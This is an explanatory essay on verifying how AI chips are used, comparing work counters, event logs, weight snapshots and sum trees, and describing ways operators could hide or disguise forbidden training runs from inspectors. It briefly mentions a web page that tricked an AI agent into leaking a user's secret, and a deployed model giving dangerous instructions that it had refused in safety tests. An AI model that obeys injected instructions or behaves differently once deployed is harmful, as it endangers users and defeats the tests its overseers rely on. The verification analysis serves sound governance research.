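In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's data-centre B200. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. With 30 seconds of readings, their software was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training a model, and it was almost as accurate with five seconds.

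Training is recognisable partly because it takes more computation than running a model. After the model has processed some text, the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. An operator can hide this to some extent by mixing training with other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises. The hardest to detect were designed by someone who could examine an earlier version of the detection software. The improved software recognised between 43% and 87% of these when it had not seen that method before.

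The researchers describe their measurements as content-agnostic and privacy-preserving because they don't include the model's weights, training data or settings. This protects the most valuable secrets, but whether and when a company is training can also be secret. The researchers' results depend on the operator not forging the readings.

An inspector can avoid that problem by measuring the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of unrelated work. Their software distinguished training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

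The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, when the chip spends most of its time moving data and draws less power. A work counter would probably also rise more slowly then. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model. An honest company might have to accept a similar slowdown to keep its schedule private.

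Other physical signals have revealed far more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which specialised parts of a model had processed each token. A work counter records nothing so detailed, but these experiments show that it is risky to judge a signal only by what it was meant to measure.

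In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 and trained software to recognize declared work, including idle time, and flag anything different. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among users' requests, typically within three seconds.

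This approach requires the operator to declare every kind of work in advance and let the inspector record it. When Kimpson left out the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, the software flagged all of that stage as suspicious. It also raised alarms for undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. An honest operator would have to explain each alarm, and the explanation could reveal more than the signal did. The tests used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters, so it is unclear how many kinds of work a large site would have to declare.

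These experiments are relevant only by analogy, because measuring current is not the same as counting work. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 samples a second and detected changes in the current but not its steady level, so adding up its output would not give the chip's total work. A monthly counter reading gives that total but doesn't show changes during the month. The measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used are closer to those from a counter read every second, but their software used nine signals and the counter would supply only one. None of the three studies tested how well operation counts alone identify a workload.

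### What log entries expose

An inspector with an event log has to infer much less. Even the simple log with one entry a minute would show when each job ran, how much computation it used and how much data it exchanged with other chips. A competitor who knew when a large training run started could guess when a new model would be ready.

Job entries can also reveal a company's research plans. If a developer runs 40 short training jobs with different programs and then uses one of those programs on thousands of chips for a month, an inspector can tell from the log which experiment succeeded. Cloud companies' logs also expose their customers' activities. Knowing that a particular customer's computing had suddenly increased could be very valuable to an investor.

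Replacing names and programs with hashes hides only some of the information. An inspector can still tell when two jobs used the same program, because the hashes match. If every entry includes a hash of the list of chips working together, the inspector can find the size of the job by counting the chips with the same hash. Inspectors can also uncover hashed information by guessing it. For example, an inspector who suspects that a customer is one of 1,000 companies can hash all 1,000 names and look for a match. The chip can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the information before hashing it, and using a new value for each entry.

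Logs of individual kernels can expose the design of a model. Most language models are transformers, which pass data through a stack of similar layers. If the same sequence of kernels repeats 80 times as the model reads a piece of text, the model probably has 80 layers. The amount of work in each kernel gives another clue. In a common design, one multiplication in each layer takes

2 × tokens × width × (4 × width)

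operations, where the width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. If the log shows 2.2×10^12 operations for 4,096 tokens, the width is about 8,192. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so this one has about 64 billion. Real models differ from the standard design, but someone with a complete kernel log would have many more numbers to test a guess against.

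A compute graph would remove most of the guesswork. Opening a memory snapshot could expose the model's weights, which would let the recipient run a copy.

### Keeping a log closed

The simplest protection is to give inspectors only the log's signed head and leave the entries on the operator's disks. The hash in the head reveals nothing useful about the entries if they contain secret random values, but the head also includes the number of entries. If the chip writes one entry for each job and the number rises from 900 to 940 in a day, the inspector knows the chip logged 40 jobs that day. If the chip writes an entry every minute whether or not it is busy, the number shows only how much time has passed. A log kept closed in this way discloses less than a work counter, whose total shows how much work the chip has done.

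Inspectors will want to open some entries. If the log is stored as a tree, the operator can prove that an entry belongs to it without showing the rest. The example site produces 5.3 billion one-minute entries a year, so a random sample of 300 would open about one in 18 million. Opening so few entries protects a company's overall schedule well, but snapshots are more exposed because a single one may contain an entire model.

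Petrie and Aarne suggest two rules for opening the log. One opens it only after an incident, like the "black box" on an aircraft. The other opens it after a delay, which suits secrets that lose their value over time, such as a model's launch date, but is less suitable for customers' identities. A delay also helps violators. If inspectors had to wait a year for each entry, they would first see evidence of a forbidden 90-day training run nine months after it finished.

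Old records may also reveal more as software improves. Petrie and Aarne see this as an advantage for enforcement, because inspectors could re-examine old logs with better tools and find violations they had missed. It also concerns honest operators, who can't be sure that a record that seems harmless today will remain so. For example, Radovanovic and colleagues found that a newer type of classifier inferred more from household readings than any method used in an earlier study.

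Analysing the log in a sealed environment lets inspectors use detailed evidence without seeing it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes how this could work between rival states:

- Simple devices on the data centre's network cables record the traffic and send the inspector signed hashes of it. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
- The inspector later chooses some of the hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a group of computers with no connection to the outside.
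- These computers check the data against the hashes and test whether it shows permitted work, for example by running part of it again. Several machines repeat the test so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.
- The inspector receives only an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether an approved model did the work.

The design relies on guards and physical inspections to stop either side from tampering with the equipment. The inspector must also rely on the operator's description of what each group of hashes contains until the sealed computers have checked it.

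Shiina and colleagues demonstrated a small version of sealed analysis in their system for confidential AI services. A malicious web page had tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. A second AI agent, running inside the protected environment, examined the stored messages and found the instruction that caused the leak. Its report to the service's provider left out the secret, and the user could check the log to confirm this.

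Even yes-or-no answers can disclose a lot if inspectors ask enough questions. If they could ask whether a model has more than some number of parameters, and choose a new number each time, 20 answers would identify one of a million possible sizes. The two sides therefore need to agree on the number of questions as well as their form.

### Getting a closed log opened

All of these protections assume that the operator will open the log when the rules require it. An inspector who never sees the entries learns almost nothing about the work, whereas one who has received a counter reading can use it without further cooperation from the operator.

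An operator can openly refuse to hand over log entries, delete them, or claim to have lost the key to an encrypted file. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee that records stay available, and that users may not be able to tell a hidden record from one lost in a crash. In their setting, a provider has a reputation to protect and many customers who might notice missing records. A government hiding a treaty violation may worry less about a suspicious error than about what inspectors would learn from the log.

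*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by attributing the problem to either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. This would keep operators from blaming every missing record on a malfunction and inspectors from treating every malfunction as a violation. The parties also have to settle who decides that an incident has occurred, because if the operator decides, inspectors may never see a log that is available to them only after an incident.

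The remedies for deleted entries, such as serious penalties and copies stored elsewhere, would also help against refusals. If the copies are encrypted, the parties could divide the key among three custodians, any two of whom could open the log. The operator could then no longer block an inspection by itself, but two dishonest custodians could read the whole log without permission.

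## What inspectors can reconstruct afterwards

Even an inspector who receives every record may be unable to work out what the chips did. A work counter records total work, and very different months can have the same total. The operator of the example site declares 8.3×10^24 FLOP of serving and 2.1×10^24 FLOP of small training runs. If the chips had instead spent the month training a single model with 1.04×10^25 FLOP, each counter would still have risen by an average of 1.04×10^21. The totals might vary more from chip to chip at a site that served users, but this variation would only suggest serving, not prove it.

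In their report on FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that owns its data centre and claims to use 80% of its computing for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, while using all of it to train one model. A cloud company might catch a customer doing this by monitoring which servers were connected to one another, but no cloud company is watching a developer that owns its data centre. In a less obvious version of the deception, the developer admits to all its training but describes one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

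One chip's monthly total fits in about 70 bits, so it can distinguish at most 2^70 histories, even if the counter has more bits. If each minute of the month went either to training or to serving, the chip has 2^43,200 possible histories. More frequent readings narrow the possibilities, but the difference between any two readings is also a total, so it leaves the same ambiguity about the work done between them.

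### Questions a total can answer

Some rules limit only the amount of work, whatever its purpose. If an agreement capped the example site at 1.2×10^25 FLOP a month, two counter readings from each chip would show that the site had complied. An inspector could get the same answer by adding up event log entries, but only with every entry from every chip, and only if the chips had measured the amounts themselves.

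A pledge to keep chips idle is even easier to check, because two equal counter readings show that the chip did nothing in between. Treaty proposals include such pledges. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a regime where operators switch off any hardware whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors continuously confirm that it stays off. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could confirm this from outside the building by checking its power supply and perhaps its heat. They warn that a shutdown would be costly if the chips did valuable work or shared a building with other important computers.

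A counter that keeps its value without power would let inspectors check twice instead of continuously, and it would reveal even a few hours of work in an otherwise idle year. The agreement would need a small allowance for maintenance and testing. If each chip could run for a minute a day at the H100's peak speed, 10,000 chips could do at most 2.2×10^23 FLOP in a year, about 2% of the EU threshold.

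An empty log is weaker evidence of inactivity than an unchanged counter. If the operator's software decides what to record, the log may be empty because the chips were idle or because the software didn't record their work. An empty log proves inactivity only if the chip itself creates an entry whenever it works. Inspectors then need to check only that the entry number in the signed head hasn't changed, because that number acts as a counter.

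It is much harder to prove that busy chips did not do a particular kind of work. Ansari lists such "negative claims" among those FlexHEG could support, but they rely on compute accounting, in which the operator explains what the total compute was used for.

The longer the period, the larger the share of the site's work the operator must explain. A training run that began and ended within the month on these chips cannot have used more than the site's total of 1.04×10^25 FLOP. The inspector can therefore rule out a run above 10^25 FLOP by confirming that about 3.5% of the total went to other work. Over two months, the site does 2.07×10^25 FLOP, and the share rises to 52%. Over a year it is 92%, so the inspector would need a reliable explanation for nearly all the chips' work.

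Totals alone can rule out a large training run at a small site. At the example's average speed, a site with fewer than about 790 chips can't reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, whatever it runs. But Scher and Thiergart expect progress in distributed training, which spreads one run across several data centres, to make such exclusions unreliable. The inspector would then have to add up the totals for all the sites that could have worked together.

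### Questions that need entries

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to each model, so an inspector needs to know which work went into which model. Some treaty proposals have the same requirement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the total FLOP used for training and enforce the limit by monitoring chips. With job entries, an inspector can add up the work recorded under each job ID. At the example site, this would give a separate figure for each of the small training runs that make up the declared 2.1×10^24 FLOP.

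An operator could disguise one long run by splitting it into jobs with different IDs. To help inspectors detect this, log entries could also include a hash of the model's weights at the start and end of each job. If a job's starting hash matched an earlier job's ending hash, it continued that earlier job. A missing match would prove little, because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. Shavit suggests requiring every training run to begin with random weights produced by a known generator from a short starting number, or seed. An inspector could then regenerate the weights and confirm that the run didn't start from an earlier model. A developer who continued training an earlier model would have to declare both stages as one run.

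Other rules concern the order of events. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers, before they deploy a frontier model widely, to test whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. The counter's total is the same whether the tests came before or after deployment. A hash chain fixes the order of entries on one chip, but the tests and the deployment may have run on different chips with separate chains. If the inspector sends every chip a new random number each day and the chips log it, entries that follow Tuesday's number must have been made after the inspector sent it. To establish a finer order, chips could include their latest hashes in the messages they exchange and log the hashes they receive.

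Entries can also show which chips worked together, provided that they record communication.

Suppose a deployed model gives someone dangerous instructions that it refused to give in safety tests. Investigators would want to know whether the operator deployed the same weights it had tested, and whether any training took place in between. Log entries with hashes of the weights could answer both questions. Investigators could learn from the counter only how much work the chips did between the tests and the incident.

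### Unaltered records can still be false

A hash chain protects a false label as well as a true one, but the chip's own measurements make a false label harder to defend. If an operator labels 8,000 chips as serving users, and the measurements show them all exchanging large amounts of data in step with one another, the operator has to explain why. However, the experiments on recognising workloads showed that an operator can disguise training by accepting slower training. Evidence that is very difficult to produce without doing the declared work would be better.

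### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Shavit's scheme uses a model's weights as evidence. The weights change with every training step, and their values depend on the starting weights, the data, the order of the data and the settings. A long list of weights from the middle of a run is therefore almost unique to that run. The full scheme adds training records and physical inspections to the memory snapshots described earlier.

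The chip's firmware takes each snapshot at a random moment, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before a snapshot. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of the model, but even that part has millions or billions of values.

For each training run, the operator keeps a transcript containing the settings and seed, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model. The operator gives the inspector hashes of the transcript and must match every snapshot on an inspected chip to a transcript. Small runs need transcripts too, because otherwise the inspector can't tell whether a few million weights came from a small run or a large one.

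To check a transcript, the inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. The operator supplies the first checkpoint of each pair, and the training data used after it, to a sealed group of computers that both sides trust. These computers repeat that segment of training and compare the result with the second checkpoint. The check allows a small difference, because rounding and timing vary slightly even between honest repetitions.

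Repeating a sample of a run takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. For the small training runs at the example site, re-running 1% would take 2.1×10^22 FLOP, or about a month on 20 chips. If a tenth of a transcript's segments are false, checking 22 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false segment.

A verified transcript contains far more information than any total. An inspector can use the sealed computers to calculate the run's FLOP, search the training data for prohibited material, find what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and test the finished model's abilities. Snapshots from chips that serve users are simpler to check, because a finished model's weights don't change and should match those of a model the operator has declared.

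### How many chips to inspect

The operator has physical control of the chips and might disable the firmware, so Shavit doesn't rely on reports sent over a network. Inspectors choose chips at random and either visit them or have the operator bring them to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. One incriminating snapshot, or one chip with damaged security, is enough to expose the run, so they don't need to inspect every chip.

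The number of chips to inspect in each period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- p is the chance of detection the inspector wants;
- H is the size of run that counts as large, in FLOP;
- a is the most FLOP one chip can do in a day;
- C is the number of chips the operator has;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- Tₘ is the number of days between inspections;
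- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.

The formula is based on q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence. To do H FLOP in T days, the operator needs at least H ÷ aT chips, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is H ÷ aTC. The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot in Tₘ days is 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Multiplying the two gives q. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − q)^s, and the formula gives the s that reduces this to 1 − p. The last factor, Tₘ ÷ T, reduces the number of chips inspected per period when a run is long enough for several rounds of inspections.

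A snapshot from early in a run isn't incriminating, because the operator might have stopped before the run became large. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOP, which continue for another H FLOP after passing the limit of H. To cover runs of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector sets H at 5×10^24 FLOP. A snapshot taken after that many FLOP would disprove the example operator's declaration, since its declared training totals only 2.1×10^24 FLOP.

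Suppose the run lasts 30 days, inspections are 30 days apart, each chip averages 0.1 snapshots a day, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of detection. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, one chip can do 8.64×10^19 FLOP a day. Then

H ÷ aTC = 5×10^24 ÷ (8.64×10^19 × 30 × 10,000) = 0.193

1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) = 0.950

0.193 × 0.950 = 0.183

s ≥ log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − 0.183) = 11.4

so the inspector needs to check 12 of the 10,000 chips. They would hold about 36 snapshots between them. If the declaration is true and the chips divide their time in the same proportions as the work, about 29 of the snapshots will match finished models and the other seven will match small training runs.

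The figure of twelve is cautious because it assumes the operator did the second half of the run on as few chips as possible, about 1,930 running at full speed. If all 10,000 chips spent the month on the forbidden run at their usual speed, the run would pass 5×10^24 FLOP after 14.5 days. Each chip would have a 79% chance of saving a snapshot during the rest of the month, so inspecting only two chips would give a 95% chance of detection.

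Using fewer chips for longer does little to help the operator avoid detection. With half as many chips and twice as many days, each inspected chip is less likely to have taken part, but the inspector can check a second round of 12 chips. The chance of detection falls only from 91% to 90%. Shavit found that the drop stayed below 5% in all the cases tested, even for runs that took 100 times as long.

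The number of chips an inspector must check depends on what fraction of the operator's chips a forbidden run would need. If the operator had a million chips instead of 10,000, the same run would be harder to find among them, and the inspector would need to check about 1,260 a month. Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, perhaps on a government's orders. Shavit proposes sampling from all their chips as one pool.

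Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that detecting runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would require about 470 inspectors if Shavit's other assumptions held.

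All of this happens after the chips have done the work, so inspectors might find a forbidden run a month after it finished, when the operator could already have copied the model elsewhere. Inspectors could catch a run before it reached the limit by choosing a smaller H and sampling chips continuously, but they would then need to inspect more chips.

### What later work found

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems. Researchers have since made some of them easier and found new difficulties with others.

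Repeating part of a training run gives useful evidence only if an honest repetition produces nearly the same result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) found that training on three types of GPU gave different results even with the same software version, the same seed and settings meant to remove randomness. The trusted computers may therefore need the same type of chip as the operator, as Shavit anticipated. Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic because they think that inspectors can control the variation with little overhead for inference, and that in some training experiments it was small compared with the signs of cheating.

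False transcripts are a harder problem. An operator could join pieces of two unrelated runs and present them as one. If the transcript has 1,000 segments and only the segment with the join is false, checking 22 segments at random has a 2.2% chance of finding it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds tests that require little enough computation to run on every segment. One measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which would probably reveal a join as a sudden jump. Another checks whether each checkpoint performs unusually well on the data that the transcript lists just before it, as it should, because models remember recent training data especially well.

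The memory test has gaps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* questions whether models always remember recent data in this way. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can remember all the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data, which such tests rarely detect. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could write training code that copies in precomputed weights instead of learning them. They consider the existing checks promising but note that testing has been limited and that no proof rules out new attacks.

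Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model often produces its own training data as it learns. Shavit had suggested that operators commit to their data before a run starts, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will capture, but they can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data, but this gives the inspector another process to verify.

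Mathematical proofs would remove the need for sampling. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could prove that each training step was correct without revealing the data or the model. *OVIG* (2026) still finds that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, which is 10,000 times smaller than the 100-billion-parameter model in earlier examples.

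Liu and Sharma's own method is closer to an event log. For every training step, it adds an entry to a hash chain. The entry contains a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed grid of random numbers, which condenses them into a much smaller set of numbers. A cheat could still alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, but only by altering many of them at once, which makes the change easier to detect when the software repeats a randomly chosen step.

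Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. That may be too much for developers of frontier models, since Shavit expected a 20% overhead to be much harder to accept than 1%. The faster version also assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter a piece of disguised software. This is more plausible in academic publishing, for which the method was designed, than when the trainer is a government with its own hackers. And because the trainer chooses which runs to record, the record can't show that no other run took place.

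Shavit's snapshots are meant to fill that gap, but the firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem if the operator tries to disguise them. Other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, leaves no model weights to check, so Shavit would exempt some chips until inspectors could reliably distinguish such work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing the data centre's network traffic instead of searching the chips' memory, as in the sealed-analysis design described earlier. The operator must later show that the declared work accounts for all of that traffic. An inspector would still have to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

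The sampling formula also assumes that the inspector knows where all the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to named companies. Some of the others belong to smaller companies or to owners in China, but between hundreds of thousands and a few million have no known owner.

### Which record answers which question

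The table compares what an inspector could learn from accurate counters and from complete event logs.

| Inspector's question | Work counter | Event log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the site exceed a cap on all work? | Yes or no, from two readings per chip | Yes or no, if the chips measured the work in each entry |
| Were the chips idle? | Yes, if the readings are equal | Yes, if all work creates an entry and there are no new ones |
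| Could a run here have exceeded 10^25 FLOP? | No, if the total is lower; otherwise unknown | No, if verified entries account for enough other work |
| Was 80% of the work serving? | Unknown | Yes or no, if snapshots or measurements support the labels |
| How much work went into one model? | At most the total | The amount, if entries connect all the stages of training |
| Did safety tests come before deployment? | Unknown | Yes or no, if the chips' logs share reference points |
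| Which chips worked together? | Hints from similar totals | A list, if entries record communication |
| What data did the developer train the model on? | Unknown | The data, if the operator kept a transcript and it passes the checks |
| What led to an incident? | Only how much work came before it | Often the sequence of events, if the entries are detailed enough |
| Did unregistered chips do any work? | Unknown | Unknown, apart from any contact with registered chips |

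## Designs that combine a total with itemized entries

A chip can keep both a cumulative work counter and an itemized event log. The counter takes up 12 bytes, so a chip that already keeps a log can add one with almost no extra storage. If the log also refers to the counter, an inspector can check each against the other.

### The counter's value in every entry

The simplest way to connect the two is for each entry to give the counter's value at the start and end of the event. Each entry has to start at the value where the previous one ended, and together the entries have to account for the counter's full increase between two readings. TrInc's statements also contain an old and a new value, but its counter numbers the entries rather than measuring the work they record.

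Suppose one chip at the example site ran four jobs in the month, and its counter rose from 5,200 to 6,240 in units of 10^18 FLOP.

| Entry | Counter before | Counter after | Work | Declared as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 5,720 | 520 | Serving |
| 2 | 5,720 | 5,928 | 208 | Training |
| 3 | 5,928 | 6,100 | 172 | Serving |
| 4 | 6,100 | 6,240 | 140 | Serving |

If the operator deletes entry 2, the file jumps from 5,720 to 5,928. The inspector knows that 208 units of work are missing, but not whether they were training or serving. Unless the entries also have sequence numbers, the inspector can't tell whether the missing work was one job or fifty small ones. If the operator deletes entry 4, the last one, the file ends at 6,100 but the signed reading is 6,240, so the inspector knows that 140 units are missing. The operator can't close a gap by editing the neighbouring entries, because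 their hashes would no longer match the signed head.

Lost records are much less of a problem when the inspector knows how much work is missing from the log. If disk failures at the site destroy entries covering 5×10^23 FLOP, about 5% of the month's work, the inspector can count all of it as training. That raises the declared 2.1×10^24 FLOP of training to 2.6×10^24, still about a quarter of the EU threshold. A rule could excuse small losses like this and reserve serious penalties for gaps big enough to hide a violation.

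The counter also limits the damage from power cuts. A chip that saves its state once an hour may lose the protection on its last hour of entries. If it restarts its counter from the cautious higher figure described earlier, the gap in the log can reach 3.56×10^18 FLOP, the most an H100 could have done in that hour. An operator who cut the power every hour to keep entries unprotected would make the chip look as if it had run at full speed all month, with no protected entries to account for the work.

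Running totals also expose jobs that the operator's software never asked the chip to log, because the counter values have a gap even though the entry numbers are consecutive. The operator can only avoid this gap by extending a true entry to cover the hidden work, for example by recording everything from 5,200 to 5,928 as serving. The operator has then made a false statement about a particular amount of work at a particular time, and can't blame it on a disk failure. The inspector can check the statement against a memory snapshot or by rerunning part of the job.

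A real design would need a few more rules. A chip may switch between two jobs many times a second, so one entry per job would produce overlapping ranges. The chip could instead close an entry every minute and divide that minute's work among the jobs that ran. Start-up tests and other housekeeping also advance the counter, so they need entries of their own. Finally, the chip should close its current entry before it answers an inspector, and put both records into one signed statement:

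Sign(chip ID, W, n, hₙ, nonce)

Here W is the counter's value, n is the number of entries and hₙ is the latest hash. The statement takes 164 bytes, compared with 124 for a counter reading, and the chip has to protect 52 bytes between readings. The log needn't grow, because a running total fits in the 12 bytes that the one-minute entry described earlier already has for the work done in that minute.

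### Trees that carry sums

An operator can prove how much of a month's work was training without handing over the log entries by using a hash tree in which each branch stores the sum of the work below it as well as a hash.

Suppose each branch of a tree built from the table's four entries carries two sums, the first for serving and the second for training. The branch for entries 1 and 2 has (520, 208), and the branch for entries 3 and 4 has (312, 0), so the root has (832, 208). The root's two sums total 1,040, which matches the rise in the counter, and serving accounts for 80% of that total. If the chip's protected logger builds the tree and signs the root, the arithmetic is right, and the operator can show the root alone. To prove the total for the second half of the log, the operator shows the branch with (312, 0) and the hash and sums of the branch beside it. In a year of one-minute entries,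 fewer than 40 branches can cover any period exactly.

The labelled branches described earlier use the same principle, which Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation. The designer chooses what to extract from each entry and a fixed rule, such as addition, for combining the values of two branches. Storing two 12-byte sums with each 32-byte hash, for example, increases the size of a branch to 56 bytes, so the proof for one entry in a year of one-minute entries grows from about 640 bytes to 1,120.

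The same structure lets an operator delete old entries openly. The operator removes a whole branch but keeps its hash and its sums, so the remaining tree still adds up to the same root. Crosby and Wallach tried this on a log of four million events, keeping only those from one computer. This removed 98% of the events and reduced the log to 2.3% of its original size. At an AI site, the operator could discard last year's serving entries and still prove how much serving they recorded. Inspectors would have to finish any checks on those entries first, because nobody can prove anything about an individual entry once its branch is deleted.

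A tree for the whole site would hide the differences between chips, but it would be less secure. The operator's own software would have to build it from the readings of 10,000 chips, so the operator could falsify the total.

Cryptocurrency exchanges have run into this problem. After the Mt. Gox exchange collapsed in 2014, several of them began using sum trees to prove how much money they owed to customers. Each customer checks that the tree includes their own balance, and nobody else sees the full list. An early version calculated each branch's hash as

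h = H(s ‖ h_left ‖ h_right)

where s is the combined sum. The formula fixes the combined sum but not the two amounts that went into it. In terms of AI chips, suppose that chips 1 and 2 each did 200 units of training, and the operator publishes a combined sum of 200 instead of 400. An inspector who checks chip 1 sees a signed reading of 200, and the operator says that chip 2 did nothing. A second inspector who checks chip 2 hears that chip 1 did nothing. Both calculate 200 and get the right hash. They would discover the lie only by comparing notes.

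The remedy is to hash each side's sum separately:

h = H(s_left ‖ h_left ‖ s_right ‖ h_right)

The operator must now choose one pair of amounts, and no pair that totals 200 can satisfy both inspectors. Crosby and Wallach's formula already includes each branch's values in this way.

Other mistakes are simpler. If the tree accepts negative numbers, an invented chip with −200 units of training cancels out a real chip's 200 units. If two chips with equal totals have no unique IDs, the operator can use one entry for both. Some exchanges shortened their hashes to 8 bytes, which makes it practical to find two different records with the same hash after about four billion attempts. The inspector can prevent the first two mistakes by requiring exactly one signed reading for each registered chip.

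The inspector can also use the sums to decide where to look. Since every operation has to appear under some label, hidden training must inflate another category, most likely serving. The inspector can start at the root and walk down the tree, choosing a branch at each fork with probability proportional to the serving work recorded under it. Every claimed unit of serving then has the same chance of selection, however the operator has spread it among the chips. If a tenth of the claimed serving is actually training, 29 walks have a 95% chance of reaching some of it. The inspector still needs evidence from outside the tree to recognise the work as training.

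Each walk reveals the sums of the branches it passes, including the exact total of the neighbouring chip. Replacing these sums with cryptographic commitments can hide the values while still letting anyone add them together. The operator must then prove that none of the values is negative, without revealing them.

A designer can also link a summary to its details without a tree. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes software for customers who want to check that a rented GPU is the one they are paying for. The software times how quickly each part of the chip reaches different areas of memory, which gives a pattern specific to that chip. It condenses the measurements into a short summary, then puts a hash of the summary and a hash of the full measurements into one certificate. Checking the certificate requires neither a GPU nor the full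 data, but this check would also pass a summary that didn't match the measurements. To detect a mismatch, someone would have to open the full record and recalculate the summary. The same would be true of a work total that ordinary software had calculated from a log.

### Counting the work behind one model

The AI Act's threshold applies to each model, and thousands of chips may contribute to a single model. Petrie and Aarne sketch a way for a model's total to travel with the data. In their design, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a guarantee processor. They assume this processor can count the chip's FLOP from performance counters or from the code the chip runs, or estimate it from power use.

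If each chip keeps one tally, attaches it to any data it sends, and adds the tally of any data it receives, the chips count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a tally of 3,000. Chip A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 FLOP between them. Chips that train together exchange results constantly, so the error would soon be very large.

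Petrie and Aarne therefore keep a separate count for every chip:

1. The operator turns each chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor puts its whole list of sessions and counts in front of the data.
4. When data arrives, the receiving processor adds any sessions it hasn't seen before. For sessions already on its list, it keeps whichever count is higher.

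The lists for the two chips develop like this:

| Step | Chip A's list | Chip B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Chip A's list adds up to the correct 3,000. If A had done another 500 FLOP while waiting, its own count would be 2,500 when B's message arrived. The message would still contain the old count of 2,000, and A would keep the higher figure. This is safe because a session's count never goes down, so the lower figure must be out of date.

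A list for the 10,000 chips at the example site takes 280 kilobytes, and one for a million chips takes 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider even the larger size acceptable because chips in big training runs typically send one another gigabytes of data. If the lists became a burden, some devices on the network could combine the counts for a group of chips.

Data that leaves the site can carry a signed certificate that lists the compute from every session instead of one total. If a developer later combines two models, the lists make it possible to count shared sessions only once. Suppose one model's certificate lists 2,000 FLOP from session A and 1,000 from session B, and the other lists the same 1,000 from session B and 4,000 from session C. The combined model took 7,000 FLOP, but adding the plain totals of 3,000 and 5,000 would count session B twice and give 8,000.

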